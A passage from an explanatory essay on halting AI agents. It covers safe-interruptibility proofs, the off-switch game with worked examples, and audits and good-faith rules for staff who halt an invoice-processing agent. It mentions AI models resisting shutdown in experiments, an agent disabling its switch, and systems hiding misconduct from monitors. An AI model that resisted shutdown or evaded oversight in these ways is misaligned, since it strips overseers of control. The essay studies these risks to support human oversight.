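where *γ* is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. A forced stop does not lower this estimate, because the best next action counts even if the learner never gets to take it. A related method called Sarsa uses the value of the action that actually comes next, which during an interruption is the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes so if it uses the action it would have chosen for itself.

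The proofs require that the learner can return to every situation and keeps trying every action there forever, so they describe what it learns in the long run rather than in its first month. Pressing the button must also sometimes have no effect early on, or the learner may never explore enough. A company could hardly accept such an unreliable button on an agent that handles real money.

It is also unclear whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers commonly use these methods to train language-model agents. The result is therefore stronger evidence that agents can learn the wrong lesson from interruptions than that the invoice agent will not learn it. A model that is no longer being trained cannot learn from halts in this way, but its provider may use records of them to train the next version,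 so the company should ask the provider whether it does.

Orseau and Armstrong leave scheduled interruptions, such as a shutdown at 2:00 every morning, for later work. An agent should accept such a stop but also prepare for it, for example by not starting a large batch at 1:55. An announced drill is also a scheduled interruption. It can show how the agent winds down when it has time to prepare, but the agent will not have that time in a real emergency, so the company also needs unannounced drills.

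### The off-switch game

An agent may have a reason to avoid being halted even if it has never been halted before. Some AI models resisted shutdown in experiments by Schlatter and colleagues. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to examine when an agent would prefer to leave its off switch alone. The agent wants what its overseer wants but is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the overseer to allow it or switch the agent off.

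Suppose the action is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and switching off is worth 0. (The numbers are invented.) Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

A perfect overseer allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Deferring to her is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is better because her decision gives the agent information it lacks. A switch that went off at random half the time would give it no information, and deferring would be worth only 1.

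Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*,

which is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. That is also the chance that the agent would be wrong if it simply acted. In this example, then, deferring pays only if the overseer is wrong less often than the agent would be. If the agent were 95% sure that the action was good, the overseer would have to be wrong less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

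They also prove a more general result for an agent whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of deferring over the agent's next best option is

Δ = *σ*² × *S* − |*μ*| × *P*.

*S* measures how steeply the overseer's chance of allowing an action rises with the action's value, averaged over the agent's belief. *P* is the chance that she overrules the agent's best guess. Deferring is therefore most attractive when the agent is uncertain and the overseer is discerning.

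Abuse weakens this case for deference. Suppose deferring to an honest overseer who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. Suppose also that a manager who wants the agent to fail decides some of the cases, and that he always halts the agent, which is worth 0. If he decides a fifth of the cases, deferring is worth 4 on average. If he decides three-fifths, it is worth 2, and the agent would do just as well by ignoring everyone.

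This is a good reason to keep such a manager away from the switch, but not to let the agent judge its overseers, because an agent that overestimated their errors or trusted its own plans too much would overrule people who were right. The company still needs controls that the agent cannot alter.

The model covers only a single decision, and the agent can learn about the action only from the overseer. If the agent had another way to learn about it, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide. The agent must also share the overseer's goals, which is what is in doubt when somebody wants to halt it. In the original paper, overseers err mostly when little is at stake, but somebody who abuses a halt will choose the moment when the stakes are highest.

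Making an agent less sure of itself also has a downside. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent with more doubt than the evidence warrants defers more but produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. An invoice agent that asked about every payment would never bypass its overseers, but it would send them more requests than they could handle.

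### What to record about each halt

The game takes the overseer's error rate as given. A company can estimate its own by auditing its halts, perhaps once a year.

| What to record | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of needless halts, by who ordered them and who gained | Halts for private advantage | Alert staff may order more halts of both kinds |
| Time from the first sign of trouble to the halt | Staff who hesitate or cannot reach the controls | An average can hide one halt that took all night |
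| Time from the halt to the restart | Stalling | A quick restart may mean that nobody looked for the cause |
| Renewals, and what the reviewers learned before each one | Reviews that make no progress | Some repairs really are slow |
| Alarms that nobody acted on | Missed halts | Most of them were probably false |

Someone who neither ordered the halt nor gained from it should decide whether it was unnecessary. The reviewer should record separately whether there was a hazard and whether whoever ordered the halt had reasonable grounds to suspect one. A second reviewer helps, but two reviewers can agree and still be wrong. When Perez checked 24 incidents on which his two language models had given the same answer, he overruled that answer in five.

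Auditors need to investigate a random sample of ignored alarms, because nobody complains about a hazard that hasn't been discovered. Suppose the clerks dismissed 300 alarms in a year, and the auditor investigates 30 of them and finds one real theft. Her best estimate is that the clerks missed ten thefts, though the true number could plausibly be from one to about fifty. The estimate is rough, but an audit that looked only at halts would have found none of these thefts.

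The number of alarms may fall because the monitor has stopped working. Perez also cites Joseph Carlsmith's argument that a more capable system may avoid only the misconduct it expects people to detect, so fewer warning signs would not mean less danger.

### Why a few suspicious halts prove little

The following audit is invented. As before, the head of payments expects the agent to replace half of his staff.

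| Who ordered the halts | Halts | Needless | Share needless | Typical time to restart | Renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 20 | 6 | 30% | 2 hours | 1 |
| Finance director | 10 | 3 | 30% | 5 hours | 2 |
| Head of payments | 4 | 3 | 75% | 26 hours | 5 |

His record looks bad, but it covers only four halts. If he were as careful as everyone else, with a 30% chance that any one halt was needless, he would still have an 8.4% chance of at least three needless halts in four. In an audit of ten equally careful people with four halts each, there is a 58% chance that at least one would have a record this bad.

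How suspicious the auditor should be also depends on how common such abuse is. Suppose 1 manager in 20 would halt a system for his own benefit, and 75% of such a manager's halts are needless. The record then raises the probability that the manager under audit is one of them from 5% to about 23%. He is still more likely to be honest and unlucky. He may also work the shift when most new suppliers send their first invoices, which would make his decisions harder than the clerks'.

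If the pattern continued until 15 of his 20 halts were needless, the probability of that happening by chance would be about 1 in 23,000, but the company shouldn't wait that long to investigate. The auditor can compare his written reasons with the agent's records and check whether his halts cluster just before reports on the agent's performance. The auditor should also examine the long restarts and frequent renewals, although one innocent cause, such as a slow repair, may explain both. In the meantime, another manager should review his halts, since recusal doesn't require proof of bad faith.

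The auditor should apply the same test to people who gain when the agent keeps running. If most of the ignored alarms reached the director in the quarter when her bonus depended on the agent's savings, that pattern deserves as much attention as the halts by the head of payments.

### Protecting people who halt in good faith

Penalising everyone who orders a needless halt would punish many people for deciding correctly, though it would be the simplest way to reduce such halts. In the earlier example, halting the queue cost £2,000 and could save £20,000, so the company wanted a halt whenever the chance of theft was above 10%. Nearly nine in ten of the halts that clerks order at just over 10% will be needless, but the company is still better off with them.

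Suppose a clerk loses £200 of her bonus for a needless halt, and expects to lose £300 if she ignores an alarm that turns out to be real. If *p* is the chance of theft, halting is better for her only when 300*p* is more than 200 × (1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 40%. So she will ignore every alarm where the chance of theft is between 10% and 40%. At 30%, ignoring the alarm costs the company £6,000 on average, while halting costs £2,000. The audit would show fewer needless halts, and the missed thefts might not surface for months.

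A good-faith rule protects anyone who halts the agent because she honestly suspects a hazard and has some reasonable basis for it, given what she knows and the time she has. It can also require her to record her reasons within the hour and disclose any interest in the outcome. She loses the protection if she invents evidence or hides such an interest, but not if she is merely wrong. Anyone who wants to discipline her must show she acted in bad faith.

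Existing laws offer only limited help with this. Perez explains that California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the person who used it what happened next. But these laws don't protect people who stop the system, and a theft from one company would fall far short of a catastrophe, so the invoice company has to write its own rule.

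The head of payments can claim good faith too, and he may well succeed, since nobody else can be sure what he intended. But the rule only protects him from punishment. It doesn't let him decide how long his halts last, and the company can still retrain him, narrow what he may stop, or give his review to somebody else. A dishonest manager may escape a reprimand, but that is acceptable if the rule keeps twenty honest clerks willing to act.

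The rule should also cover a clerk who looks into an alarm, reasonably decides it is false, and turns out to be wrong. If the company protected only people who halt the agent, its staff would soon halt it at every alarm to protect themselves.

Companies face similar pressures from the reputational, financial and legal risks that O'Brien and colleagues say discourage developers from restricting their own models. They recommend that developers reserve the right, in their contracts, to restrict a model in an emergency. The invoice company could agree not to claim damages for a safety halt that proves needless, provided that its provider ordered the halt in good faith and explained it within a day. It could still claim damages if the provider cut off service for commercial reasons and presented this as a safety measure.
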